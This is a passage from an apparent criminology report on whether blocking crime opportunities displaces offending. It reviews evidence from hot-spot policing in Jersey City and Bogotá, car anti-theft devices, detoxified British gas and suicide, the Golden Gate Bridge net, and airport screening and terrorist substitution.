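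Crime reports would have missed much of this activity, so trained observers watched single street blocks for twenty minutes at a time. They made more than 6,000 observations before, during and after the crackdowns. In the first month, visible prostitution fell by almost 70% at the target site, from about three incidents per observation to one. It also fell in both catchment areas. After adjustment for citywide trends, the declines there ranged from 38% to 64% depending on the period, and most were statistically significant.

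Visible drug activity fell by 55% at the other site in the first month. It also fell by large percentages in the catchment areas, but they had started with so little drug activity that the falls were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Public disorder, such as loud disputes and street drinking, fell significantly in the target area and both catchment areas. The observations were not a reliable guide to violent crime.

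The researchers also interviewed 98 people arrested in the two target areas. Only three prostitutes and six people from the drug site said they had moved, about one in ten in each group. Most lived close to where they worked and felt safer among people they knew. Drug dealers also feared violence from established rivals elsewhere, and one said, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in."

Not all the women who stayed in the area stopped selling sex. Some arranged to meet clients in advance to keep off the street, and several worked very late at night or very early in the morning. One tried selling drugs, but used them herself and fell out with her supplier. Observers in the street would have missed clients who came by appointment, so total prostitution fell by less than visible prostitution did. Weisburd and colleagues argue that residents still gained, since less of the trade took place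 in public.

Everyone interviewed had been arrested in a target area, a weakness that the researchers' summary does not discuss. Someone who moved across town in the first week was less likely to be arrested in the target area, and so less likely to be interviewed. An independent ethnographer who worked in and around the prostitution site found that a fair number of women had given up prostitution, which provides some check on this problem.

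The falls in the catchment areas may also have had less to do with offenders' choices than it seems. Some people active in both places spent long periods in jail, where they could not commit street crimes anywhere. Others did not know how far the crackdown extended, so they may have avoided nearby streets too. Only the second explanation concerns how offenders who are not in jail respond to blocked opportunities. The study also had no comparison sites. The researchers adjusted for citywide calls to the police instead, which cannot rule out that some local change contributed to the falls.

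### Bogotá: a study large enough to find small effects

In 2016 a new mayor of Bogotá, Colombia, took office after promising to concentrate police and city services on the worst streets. About 2% of the city's 136,984 street segments, the stretches between intersections, had accounted for all its murders and a quarter of its other reported crimes. The city let researchers choose by lottery which of 1,919 selected segments would get extra attention.

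In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) assigned 756 street segments to extra patrols and 201 to better lighting and clean-up, with 75 segments assigned to both and included in each count. Average patrol time on the streets chosen for more policing rose from about 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. The city hired no extra officers. Motorbike and foot patrols did their normal work, including stopping and searching people, but spent more of their shifts on the selected streets. Compliance with the lighting and clean-up plans was less consistent, and residents hardly noticed any improvement.

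To look for displacement, the researchers compared streets within 250 metres of a treated segment with streets further away. A simple comparison would have been misleading because streets in the dense centre had more crime to begin with and were likely to lie near a treated segment however the lottery turned out. The researchers therefore weighted each street according to its chance of ending up in its group. They also reran the lottery thousands of times on a computer to see how large a difference could arise if the measures had no effect. Without these corrections, they would have reported far more displacement than the evidence supports and been very confident in that result.

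On the treated streets, the extra patrols reduced reported crime by about 13% and the city services by about 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Together, these reductions amount to about 100 crimes. The 75 street segments that received both had 57% fewer crimes. This result was statistically significant, but the estimate depended on how the analysis adjusted for the higher crime those segments happened to have at the start.

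Crime on nearby streets seemed to rise slightly. For the patrols, the estimated increase was about one crime per sixty streets over eight months. But there were more than 50,000 such streets, and the estimated increase across both measures came to 914 crimes. The estimated net increase for the city was about 813 crimes, or 2% of the total.

That number is very uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 583 fewer crimes to 1,720 more, so the experiment did not establish that crime rose. When the researchers counted how many treated streets were nearby, rather than only checking whether there was one, the evidence of displacement disappeared. It is also hard to see how preventing about 100 crimes could displace 914. The weighted displacement quotient would be about −9, and such an absurd value is typical when a measure has had little clear effect in the treated area. Either the patrols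 deterred more crime than the estimate suggests, or much of the apparent increase nearby is noise.

The experiment is much more informative about the maximum benefit to the city. The 2019 paper rules out a citywide reduction in crime of more than 2–3%, and the journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), puts the limit at 2%. Bogotá's programme may have had no overall effect on crime, or even increased it a little, but it almost certainly did not reduce it by much.

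Property crime and violent crime seemed to respond differently. Blattman and colleagues estimate that property crimes rose by 990 across the city and violent crimes fell by 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. None of these changes was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between property and violent crime was significant at the 10% level. The researchers suggest that a thief who avoids a police patrol still wants the money and looks for another victim. Much of the city's violence is expressive, and the mayor's office attributed 81% of homicides in 2015 to fights. The result fits the earlier point that expressive crimes are less likely to move, but the evidence is weak.

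### Why Jersey City and Bogotá point in different directions

Much of the difference may come from how intensive the policing was. In Jersey City, a small area suddenly had several times as many officers, along with undercover operations and prosecutions. In Bogotá, patrols increased from about 6% of the day to 12%. Crime on the treated streets fell by a modest and uncertain amount, which left little benefit to spread to nearby streets. Arrests did not increase in Bogotá, so offenders remained free to try elsewhere.

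The crimes also differed. A drug dealer or a prostitute needs customers who know where to come, and may meet hostility on someone else's territory. A person who steals phones in Bogotá needs only another pedestrian. In the model from the previous section, moving would be much harder for the dealer than for the thief. Jersey City's burglary site would have been the best comparison, but the researchers had to drop it.

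Small studies may also be unable to detect displacement of the kind that appeared in Bogotá. Blattman and colleagues point out that a typical study of hot spots has fewer than 30 treated places for each kind of measure, and often measures spillovers only one or two blocks away. Such a study could not detect an increase of one crime per sixty streets. They also doubt some of the precise estimates in earlier reviews. In one review of 13 studies, eight estimates of the effect on nearby places were so precise that the odds of getting them by chance were below one in a thousand. The Bogotá experiment was far larger, yet its estimates never came close to that precision. If researchers have treated neighbouring streets as independent when they are not, they will have been too sure that benefits spread.

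That criticism weakens the case for diffusion, but it doesn't show that displacement is the norm. The average diffusion in an earlier review of American studies is consistent with the Bogotá data, although at the extreme end of the range. Braga and colleagues included an early version of the Bogotá results, which they described as modest displacement, and still found that diffusion was more likely than displacement across all the studies.

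Blattman and colleagues cite similar research. In Medellín, Colombia, another large trial of extra patrols had small direct effects and no clear benefits nearby. Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. In India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. A drunk driver who needs to get home has a strong reason to find another road, and usually has one available.

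The evidence from Bogotá applies more to patrols than to locks or alarms, which a thief can't wait out. The displacement objection is therefore strongest for mild, temporary policing aimed at theft, where total displacement remains possible. For lasting physical changes, the studies in Guerette and Bowers's review suggest that most of the local gain usually remains, at least when researchers check nearby areas within a year or two.

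### Movements that researchers have barely measured

Very few studies test whether crime shifts to other times. Only about 5% of the observations in Guerette and Bowers's review did so, but 11 of those 31 (36%) showed displacement, the highest rate for any type. The sample is small, and researchers may have checked the time of day mainly when they had reason to expect a change. Still, the result is consistent with the view that waiting is one of the easiest ways for an offender to adapt. CREST found temporal displacement mostly where offenders regarded extra police patrols as temporary. Burglary is especially hard to study this way because people who return from a holiday to find their home broken into often don't know which day it happened.

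A long delay, like the one before thieves found an electronic way around engine immobilisers, is even harder to detect because most evaluations end too soon. Following an area for many years also makes it harder to attribute a change to one measure, because the people, the police and the things worth stealing all change too.

Distance creates a similar problem. If all 80 burglaries missing from the town with the new locks had moved to a large city with 10,000 burglaries a year, displacement would be total. But the city's count would typically vary by more than 100 from year to year through chance alone, so nobody could detect the displacement by counting burglaries. This example illustrates Ken Pease's point about scattered crimes, which also applies to the Bogotá study, since it could not measure movement beyond 500 metres.

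Researchers can detect displacement better when they have some idea of where offenders would go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests looking further away when there is a specific reason, such as an established prostitution market across town from one that police have cracked down on. Researchers could also follow known offenders by comparing where the police caught them before and after a measure. This would miss offenders whom the police never catch, but it could detect displacement even if the crimes did not all occur within one small catchment area.

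Detecting changes of target or method also requires different evidence. CREST found only one study with signs of target displacement, in which residents marked their belongings so that stolen goods could be identified. Burglaries of homes fell, but burglaries of businesses rose. In two studies of stronger doors and other burglary precautions, burglars changed their methods, and in another, pirates changed theirs when shipping became better guarded. After one anti-burglary scheme, thefts of vehicles and bicycles rose, as did robberies and thefts from the person, and a researcher who counted only burglaries would have missed these increases.

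The low numbers do not show that such changes are rare. Police records make it fairly easy to count burglaries by street, but they often contain little information about how a burglar got in or why that house was chosen. CREST considers this an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, where the choice of target and method matters a great deal and an organisation can recruit other people.

CREST reports that after the port of Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, introduced a range of situational measures, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking. The employees, some from port companies and others from government agencies, bypassed security checks, supplied information or provided access cards. CREST classifies this as a change of offender, the only example in the studies it reviewed. The traffickers had also changed their method, from getting past the port's security to recruiting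 people whom the security was designed to let through.

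## What happens when a method is removed everywhere?

Most of the measures in the last section covered a few streets or a single district, so blocked offenders could find similar opportunities nearby. Sometimes a government can remove a method across a whole country, which makes displacement easier to measure because a car theft that moves to another town still appears in the national total. The best-studied cases are anti-theft devices in cars and the removal of poison from Britain's household gas supply. Both measures prevented far more than they displaced. However, the car devices took years to cover enough vehicles and worked least well for the expensive cars that professional thieves prefer.

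### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961 and gave owners of existing vehicles a year to install them. Manufacturers chose the steering column lock. Britain's agreement with its motor industry, which took full effect in 1971, covered only new cars.

Mayhew and colleagues sampled car thefts recorded at 23 London police stations. Cars up to three years old accounted for 20.9% of thefts in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, though their share of the cars on the road had grown from 34% to 37%. By these figures, a newer car was about half as likely to be stolen as an older one before the locks were introduced, and less than a tenth as likely afterwards.

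But the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and vehicle thefts across the country were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969. Displacement doesn't explain the whole increase, because car theft had been rising since 1961. Still, the locks protected people who bought new cars but didn't reduce the total number of thefts.

In West Germany, thefts of all motor vehicles were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. The 1976 Home Office report gave a fall of over 60% for cars, but Webb explains that this was a mistake, because the earlier figures included motorcycles and the later ones did not. Nobody knows how much car theft fell at first. By 1970 the annual number of vehicle thefts was back to its old level, but there were many more vehicles. The theft rate per vehicle had fallen for six years, and stayed low through the 1970s.

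Even West Germany's rule exempted slow mopeds, and a locked motorcycle was easier to steal than a locked car because thieves could defeat the lock more easily or carry the motorcycle away. Car theft rates kept falling while thefts of mopeds and motorcycles rose, reaching 70% of all vehicle thefts in 1980. Some of this increase was probably displacement.

Webb cites a suggestion that locking every car within a year destroyed a "culture" of car theft among juveniles. British teenagers, by contrast, could keep practising on older cars. The loss of that culture would help explain why so few thieves turned back to cars after the helmet laws. The idea is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two countries that differed in other ways.

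Mayhew and colleagues had expected casual car theft in Britain to start falling around 1980, when four in five London cars would have locks. Instead, the national car theft rate rose by about a fifth over the 1980s. This was still much slower growth than before, and thefts from inside vehicles doubled over the same decade. Police also recovered a shrinking share of stolen vehicles, which suggests that more thefts were for profit or insurance fraud and fewer for joyriding.

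### Why protecting half the cars may achieve little

Partial coverage can fail even if the device works perfectly. Suppose protected cars are scattered at random and each thief will look at five cars before giving up. A thief then fails only if all five are protected.

| Share of cars protected | Thefts remaining, out of 100 | Risk to each unprotected car, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 1.25 times |
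| 50% | 97 | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 67 | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 23 | 4.5 times |
| 100% | 0 | – |

Protecting half the cars prevents only three thefts in a hundred, because nearly every thief finds an unprotected car. Protecting 80% prevents thirty more. A more patient thief who checks up to fifty cars would still succeed more than 99% of the time if 90% of cars were protected. Stopping this thief requires protecting every car, and even that works only until someone finds another way to steal one.

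### The engine immobiliser

The engine immobiliser allowed a better test than the steering lock. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998.

Van Ours and Vollaard treated the EU rule as a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who gets a measure, much as a lottery would. Owners who buy extra security may also park more carefully or live in riskier places, so comparing them with other owners would be misleading. Under the rule, a car's year of manufacture determined whether it had the device.

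The researchers calculated theft rates for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. The immobiliser became standard in different models in different years, so they could compare cars of the same model made before and after the change, allowing for each car's age and national trends. To measure displacement, they checked whether thefts of unprotected cars rose once protected versions of the same model were on the road.

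Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the theft rate for cars with immobilisers was 72% lower than for cars without them. But the rate for older, unprotected cars rose by 26%, so over a third of the apparent benefit came from thieves switching to these cars. The researchers therefore put the net reduction at 46%. Their estimate of displacement was imprecise, and they expected displacement to shrink as owners scrapped their old cars.

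The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. Part of the difference from the 2013 paper's 46% may arise because that paper measured theft rates on a logarithmic scale and reported the results directly as percentages, which exaggerates large reductions. The exact conversion gives 37%.

Either way, the device was good value at about €50 per car. At a theft rate of 0.5% a year, a car that lasts 14.5 years has roughly a 7% chance of being stolen, so a 46% reduction prevents about one theft for every 30 cars. That comes to about €1,500 per prevented theft, or €1,700 with the later paper's figure of 34 cars. Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a vehicle theft.

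They found no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles. However, their only evidence was that motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, and it might have fallen faster without the immobiliser.

This success left some owners of older cars worse off. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* notes that owners of low-value cars are less likely to be insured against theft. In its review, 15 of 16 studies found that immobilisers reduced theft, but many of them compared groups of cars that were not alike. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database, rates immobilisers "Effective" based on an Australian study that did not examine whether thieves had moved to unsecured cars. Such a study can show that an immobiliser protects the car's owner, but not how much immobilisers reduce theft overall.

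### When coverage passed one half

*Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office report by Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), compared vehicle theft in seven countries. It estimated that half of all vehicles had immobilisers by 2000 in England and Wales, Scotland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia, but not until 2006 in the United States and Canada. In the five years before a country reached that point, the change in thefts ranged from a 33% fall to a 9% rise. In the five years afterwards, thefts fell by 34% to 46% in every country.

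The later fall in North America is good evidence that immobilisers helped reduce theft, since a worldwide trend would more likely have reached all seven countries at once. But thefts in England and Wales had been falling since 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers, and burglary fell at the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute a quarter to a half of the decline there to immobilisers. In *On the Origins of the Crime Drop*, Farrell and Brown (2016) give vehicle security a larger role, arguing that better protection for some high-risk vehicles had begun to affect theft rates in the 1980s.

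In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001 while thieves concentrated on older cars. Western Australia tried to protect those cars too. It began subsidising immobilisers for existing vehicles in 1997, but few owners took up the offer, so from 1999 it required one in any car under 25 years old that changed hands. By 2009 thefts there had fallen 64% from their peak, while Australia as a whole did not see a similar fall until 2013. This suggests that covering used cars brings the benefit sooner, although thefts in Western Australia may have started to fall before the scheme began.

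A phone company can protect its products much faster. In 2013 Apple released a software update with an activation lock, which stops a thief from using a stolen iPhone. Within three months, nearly 80% of iPhones had the update. Thefts from the person in England and Wales, a category that includes pickpocketing, fell by 24% over the following year, after rising 7% the year before.

A Mexican scheme shows what can happen when coverage stops at a border. One frequently stolen car model came with a hidden tracking device in one state but not in neighbouring states. Thefts of that model fell in the state with the tracker and rose in the neighbouring ones, while other cars in the first state were largely unaffected. The thieves apparently wanted that model and were willing to travel for it.

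### How thieves adapted

Van Ours and Vollaard point out a drawback of universal coverage, which is that it gives every thief a reason to work on the same obstacle. The Australian Institute of Criminology's paper describes car security as an "arms race", in which manufacturers introduce a device and thieves eventually defeat it. The criminologist Paul Ekblom has proposed that regulations should set how long a device must withstand attack, without prescribing one design. Manufacturers would then use different designs, so discovering how to defeat one would not expose every car.

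It took thieves about a decade to learn to defeat the immobiliser. In the meantime, some began breaking into homes for car keys or robbing drivers of them. Morgan and colleagues regard these crimes as more harmful than ordinary car theft, so in Barr and Pease's terms this was malign displacement. Equipment for bypassing the electronics later went on sale online.

Even so, thefts did not return to their old level in the years that Morgan and colleagues studied. In 2014 vehicle crime in England and Wales was about a fifth of its mid-1990s level, and London's remaining cars from the 1980s still had higher theft rates than newer ones. The researchers suggest that there may have been fewer would-be thieves, that the cost and planning may have put off casual offenders, or that other security may have helped. The most worrying possibility is that the knowledge had not yet spread.

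Western Australia gives some idea of what happens when old cars are no longer easy to steal. By 2008 the most frequently stolen cars there were less than five years old, and car thefts rose by about 15% over the next five years. The committed thieves who remained had apparently moved on to newer cars. In Britain, vehicle thefts rose slightly in the year to June 2015, for the first time in two decades, and motorcycles and scooters accounted for most of the increase.

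Vehicle theft in the United States fell by more than 70% in the three decades after 1991, but the government never made immobilisers compulsory. Hyundai and Kia sold many models without them until the early 2020s. After videos on social media showed how easy these cars were to steal, thefts of them soared. This counts against the idea that young people had lost interest in stealing cars. Many were evidently willing to steal them once they knew an easy method, so the immobilisers in other cars had probably been preventing more theft than people would have guessed from the low crime figures.

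Car theft was still a policy concern in Britain in 2026. British Progress, a policy group, criticised the government for leaving car theft out of its plans for a National Police Service. The group called it perhaps the best example of a crime "crying out for a national response".

### The British gas supply

In the late 1950s, about half of all suicides in England and Wales involved domestic gas. Over the following years, the gas industry changed its supply, mainly for commercial reasons, until household gas was no longer poisonous. Suicide deaths fell over the same period. Nobody changed the supply to prevent suicide, so a shift in attention to suicide is unlikely to have caused both the new supply and the fall in deaths.

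Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while rising in most other European countries. They argue that this was the clearest demonstration yet that blocking opportunities does not result in displacement, even for deeply motivated acts.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) had already examined the death records for 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell markedly in every group, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales, as the gas supply became less toxic. Kreitman considered whether changes in the classification of deaths could explain the pattern, and doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary organisations could have produced it. But suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups. In certain age and sex groups, these increases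 seemed to offset the fall in gas suicides, an apparent displacement that the national total does not show.

The apparent amount of displacement depends heavily on which years are compared. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives figures for 1958 and 1977, which can be compared with those for 1963 and 1975. The breakdown for 1963 is approximate because it relies on Clarke and Mayhew's figure of 40% for gas's share of suicides.

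| Year | All suicides | Domestic gas | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | almost none | about 3,690 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

The increase in suicides by other methods offset only about an eighth of the fall in gas suicides between 1963 and 1975, but almost half between 1958 and 1977. However, much of the longer-term increase came at times when displacement is an unlikely explanation. From 1958 to 1963, suicides by other methods rose by about 770 while gas suicides fell by only about 350. They rose by roughly another 240 after 1975, when almost no gas suicides were left to prevent. A general rise in suicide probably accounts for much of the increase, but the totals alone cannot prove it.

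Evidence from other countries is mixed. Total suicides did not fall in Scotland or the Netherlands when their gas became safer. In a second paper in 1989, Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide was already increasing there for other reasons, which hid the benefit. They conceded that their evidence did not rule out displacement to other methods, a more cautious position than they had taken a year earlier. Lester's analyses found signs of switching in the Netherlands but none in Scotland, Northern Ireland or Switzerland. In the United States, men may have switched when domestic gas became safer, but women apparently did not.

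Death records would also miss people who switched to a less lethal method and survived. The 1976 Home Office report raised this possibility for Birmingham, where the suicide rate fell by 45% between 1963 and 1969 and hospitals were getting better at saving people. Such displacement would be benign, but it would mean that safer gas had prevented more deaths than attempts.

Lester also compared his studies of different restrictions. All 12 analyses of gas, medicines and other means apart from firearms found fewer suicides by the restricted method, and only two clearly found more by other methods. All 19 analyses of firearms also found fewer firearm suicides, but 12 found more suicides by other methods. One of Lester's explanations is that the firearm studies mostly compared places with different levels of gun ownership, where guns were still fairly easy to get, whereas safer gas removed a method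 almost completely. If so, partial restrictions lead to more switching, as they do with car theft.

Another explanation is that some of the firearm studies estimated how common guns were from the share of suicides that involved them. Where that share is high, the share by other methods must be low, so there can appear to be switching even if nobody has switched.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In January 2024 San Francisco's bridge authority finished installing a safety net along the Golden Gate Bridge. According to BMJ Group's summary of a 2025 study in the journal *Injury Prevention*, the bridge averaged 2.48 suicides a month before work on the net began, or about 30 a year. The rate fell to 1.83 a month during installation and 0.67 in the year after completion, 73% below the original level. The local television station KTVU reported eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025, with none in the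 last six months of 2025.

The researchers could not measure whether people went to another place or used another method. The bridge is also a single site, so the net is more like a police crackdown on one street than a change to a national gas supply. Interventions by staff and volunteers may explain part of the fall in deaths. They stepped in 11 times a month in 2024, compared with 8.2 before work started. In 2025 they made 94 successful interventions, or about eight a month. Since deaths were also down, fewer people in crisis may have been coming to the bridge, but these figures don't measure what happened to those who stayed away.

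Evidence about what might happen to them comes from a much older study by Richard Seiden of the University of California, Berkeley. He traced 515 people who had been stopped from taking their lives at the bridge between 1937 and 1971. When he published the results in 1978, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. If most had been determined to find another way, far more would have died by suicide.

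Seiden's study tracked what happened to individuals after they were stopped, which studies of the net could not do, but it followed a different group. People whom a passer-by or police officer has time to stop may be more hesitant than those who die. They also received human contact, and often professional help, which a net alone does not provide. The 94% figure is still strong evidence that many suicidal crises pass, but it probably overstates how many people would survive if only a physical barrier stopped them.

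### Can a passing crisis stand in for a plan?

Clarke and Mayhew used the gas case to defend situational crime prevention. They reasoned that if removing a method prevents even suicide, it should also prevent crime, since most crime seems less deeply motivated. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people with strong feelings will always find a way to act on them, but they equated the strength of a motive with its persistence.

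Someone in a suicidal crisis may want to live a week later. Lester reports that many people, when asked hypothetically, say they would consider only one method. An obstacle that causes even a short delay could therefore save a life. In the model from earlier in the report, the value of not acting rises as the crisis passes. By contrast, a person pursuing a political goal or a steady income may still want it a year later, and can use the delay to look for another method.

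People who plan crimes can also learn from one another. The first thieves to defeat the immobiliser could sell equipment to others, so one success weakened the protection for many cars. Every immobiliser also has to let the right key start the car, which gives thieves something to imitate, whereas nobody, however skilled, could make the new gas supply poisonous again.

Some people plan suicide over a long period rather than acting on impulse. The gas figures include both groups, and the studies did not separate them, so the national decline does not show how the most determined people responded.

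Car theft gives a more direct comparison, because joyriders and professionals faced the same device. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated the immobiliser's effect separately for five classes of car. Their estimates, converted exactly into percentages, show that thefts fell by about half in the two cheapest classes, which attract more casual thieves, and by 27% to 29% in the two middle classes. For executive cars, a likelier target for professionals, the estimated fall was only 15% and could have been due to chance. The true gap between the classes may be somewhat smaller, because some expensive cars probably had immobilisers before the devices became standard.

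## Do terrorists switch to other kinds of attack?

Terrorists use or threaten violence for a political goal, and try to frighten many more people than they attack. They often work in organised groups and plan for months, so they seem more likely than car thieves to find another method when a government blocks one. The best-studied test is airport screening, which spread around the world from 1973. Hijackings fell sharply, while kidnappings and assassinations rose. Some terrorists probably did switch to other kinds of attack. Some economists conclude that they replaced one kind with another almost one for one, but the evidence for this is weak, partly because many of the hijackers who stopped were not terrorists.

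### The fall in hijackings

In 1969 there were 39 hijackings or attempted hijackings of flights from US airports. Many hijackers at the time wanted to reach Cuba, and others wanted a ransom. US airports installed metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and there were only two attempts on flights from the United States that year. Airports in other countries gradually installed detectors too.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985. They used the time between attempts to estimate how various policies changed the rate of new ones. Their coefficients imply that after early 1973 the rate was about 80% lower for flights from the United States and 48% lower for flights from elsewhere. They also cite the economist William Landes, who estimated that without the new measures there would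 have been 41 to 67 more hijackings, mostly American, between 1973 and 1976, when only 11 took place.

Metal detectors may not explain all of the fall in hijackings. On 3 February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and two days later the US aviation regulator required police officers at every passenger checkpoint. Dugan and colleagues could not separate the effects of these two measures from the effect of metal detectors, because all three were introduced within a month.

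They also found that hijacking attempts became more frequent after several hijackings had succeeded within a short time. If success attracts imitators, screening may have prevented some hijackings by people who never reached a checkpoint, because they had fewer successes to copy.

### The case for substitution

The economists Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. For kidnappings, the equation looks roughly like this:

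kidnappings this quarter = constant + effect of recent kidnappings + effect of other recent attacks + effect of screening × S + chance

S is 0 before screening began and 1 afterwards, so the effect of screening is any lasting shift in kidnappings that recent attacks do not predict. Because each kind of attack helps predict the others, the method can also pick up indirect effects. For example, if quarters with few hijackings tend to be followed by quarters with many kidnappings, a lasting fall in hijackings will lead the model to predict more kidnappings.

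Enders and Sandler found that screening reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and barricade incidents, in which attackers hold hostages inside a building. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that each quarter there were 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations.

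A group that wants to bargain has reason to switch from hijackings to other kinds of hostage-taking. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, point out that both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, they are close substitutes because they share the properties that matter to the offender.

A second example is the fortification of US embassies in October 1976. Sandler reports that attacks on US diplomatic targets then fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. But assassinations of diplomatic and military staff rose, because attackers could wait for them to leave the compound. This switch is easier to believe than one from hijacking to assassination, since the attackers may have wanted to kill the same people all along.

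According to Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists switched one-for-one from hijackings to other complex attacks, so airport metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents. The 1993 estimates don't quite fit that description, since they amount to 19 additional attacks for 14 fewer hijackings, before subtracting the falls in threats and in attacks on diplomats. A group might be able to carry out several other attacks with the resources needed for one hijacking. Some of the 19 may also have had nothing to do with screening.

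### Why the Campbell review does not settle the matter

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 works on terrorism for the Campbell Collaboration. They found only seven evaluations of counter-terrorism measures that met their standard of moderate rigour, apart from a few medical studies. Five of the seven covered airport security, and Lum and colleagues averaged their findings:

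| Outcome | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

The last row averages separate findings, so it doesn't show that screening left the total number of attacks unchanged. Suppose screening leads to 6 fewer hijackings, 6 more kidnappings and 6 more assassinations, so that the total rises by 6. If two papers report the fall in hijackings and one paper reports each of the increases, the average of the four findings is zero. The average therefore depends on how often researchers reported each result. Some outcomes also overlap, since a bombing that kills someone can count both as a bombing and as an attack with deaths.

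The five studies are not independent either. Landes looked only at hijackings, so all the evidence of substitution comes from the other four. Enders, Sandler and Jon Cauley wrote these in various combinations, mostly using the same chronologies of attacks. In effect, the review averages several analyses of one historical episode. Lum and colleagues warn that many of the findings may not be independent. They also note that one study counted attacks by month and others by quarter, and they describe their averages as illustrative only.

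Their average estimate for embassy protection was a fall of 0.45 attacks per period, which could easily be due to chance. That average also combines attacks on embassies with the kinds of attack that might have replaced them, so it cannot show whether fortification protected the embassies.

CrimeSolutions rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but cautions that four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988 and their findings may not apply to airports today.

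### Who stopped hijacking planes?

Enders and Sandler's attack counts include many hijackings by people who were not terrorists in the ordinary sense. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that a US domestic flight forced to Cuba counts as transnational terrorism if the hijacker had a political purpose, including asylum. A hijacker who wanted to get to Cuba would have no reason to switch to another kind of attack, such as kidnapping.

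Dugan and colleagues classified a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers used force or threats to achieve a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear. Of the attempts they analysed, 123 (about 15%) met this definition.

Sandler puts the average before 1973 at about 64 hijackings a year, or some 320 from 1968 to 1972. Even if all 123 terrorist hijackings happened in those five years, they made up less than two-fifths of the total. If terrorists accounted for the same share of the later fall, screening stopped at most five or six terrorist hijackings a quarter. Each would have had to be replaced by three or four other attacks to produce the 19 extra kidnappings, assassinations and other incidents. This calculation is rough because the two sets of records use different definitions, but it suggests that one-for-one substitution is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

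The evidence that screening deters terrorists is weaker than the evidence that it deters other hijackers. Dugan and colleagues found that the rate of non-terrorist hijackings fell significantly after the 1973 measures, by about 63%. The estimated fall in terrorist hijackings was 47%, which was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the true figure could be anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of 17%. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies affected ordinary hijackers but not terrorists, though they acknowledge that the difference between the two groups gives only weak support to the idea that terrorists respond less.

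Their study covers only hijackings, so it can't show what terrorists did instead. For a better test, researchers have used the Global Terrorism Database, a large public record of attacks, to follow groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors arrived. They found a complicated mixture of displacement and diffusion of benefits across methods, targets and weapons, which makes it hard to defend the claim that terrorists always switch or the claim that they never do. Following these groups also gives better evidence than the worldwide totals, which can be distorted by people hijacking planes to reach Cuba.

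### Would other attacks have risen anyway?

Airport screening spread worldwide, so Enders and Sandler had no control area and had to compare the years before 1973 with the years after. Their results depend on how well their model predicts what terrorists would have done without screening.

The early 1970s were a bad time to make that prediction because the number of attacks was changing so much from year to year. Sandler's figures, taken from the US State Department, show transnational attacks rising from 125 in 1968 to 558 in 1972, before the metal detectors were in place, then falling to 345 in 1973. Hijackings can't explain a fall of 213, since even 14 fewer a quarter would be only 56 a year. The total rose again over the next few years but stayed below its 1972 level. Attacks averaged about 290 a year from 1968 to 1972 and 399 from 1973 to 1977, so terrorism appears to have grown after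 screening began if the five-year averages are compared, but to have shrunk if the comparison starts from 1972.

Hostage-taking also seems to rise and fall in long cycles. Enders, Parise and Sandler (1992), in *A time‐series analysis of transnational terrorism*, found cycles of 18 quarters, or four and a half years, in both hostage events and assassinations. The 1993 study had only 20 quarters of data from before screening, barely more than one full cycle. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler see the clearest sign of a switch in the three years after January 1973, when other hostage incidents rose sharply. Part of that increase could have been a cyclical upswing that would have happened anyway. Including past attacks in the model helps with this problem, but one cycle provides little data for estimating the pattern.

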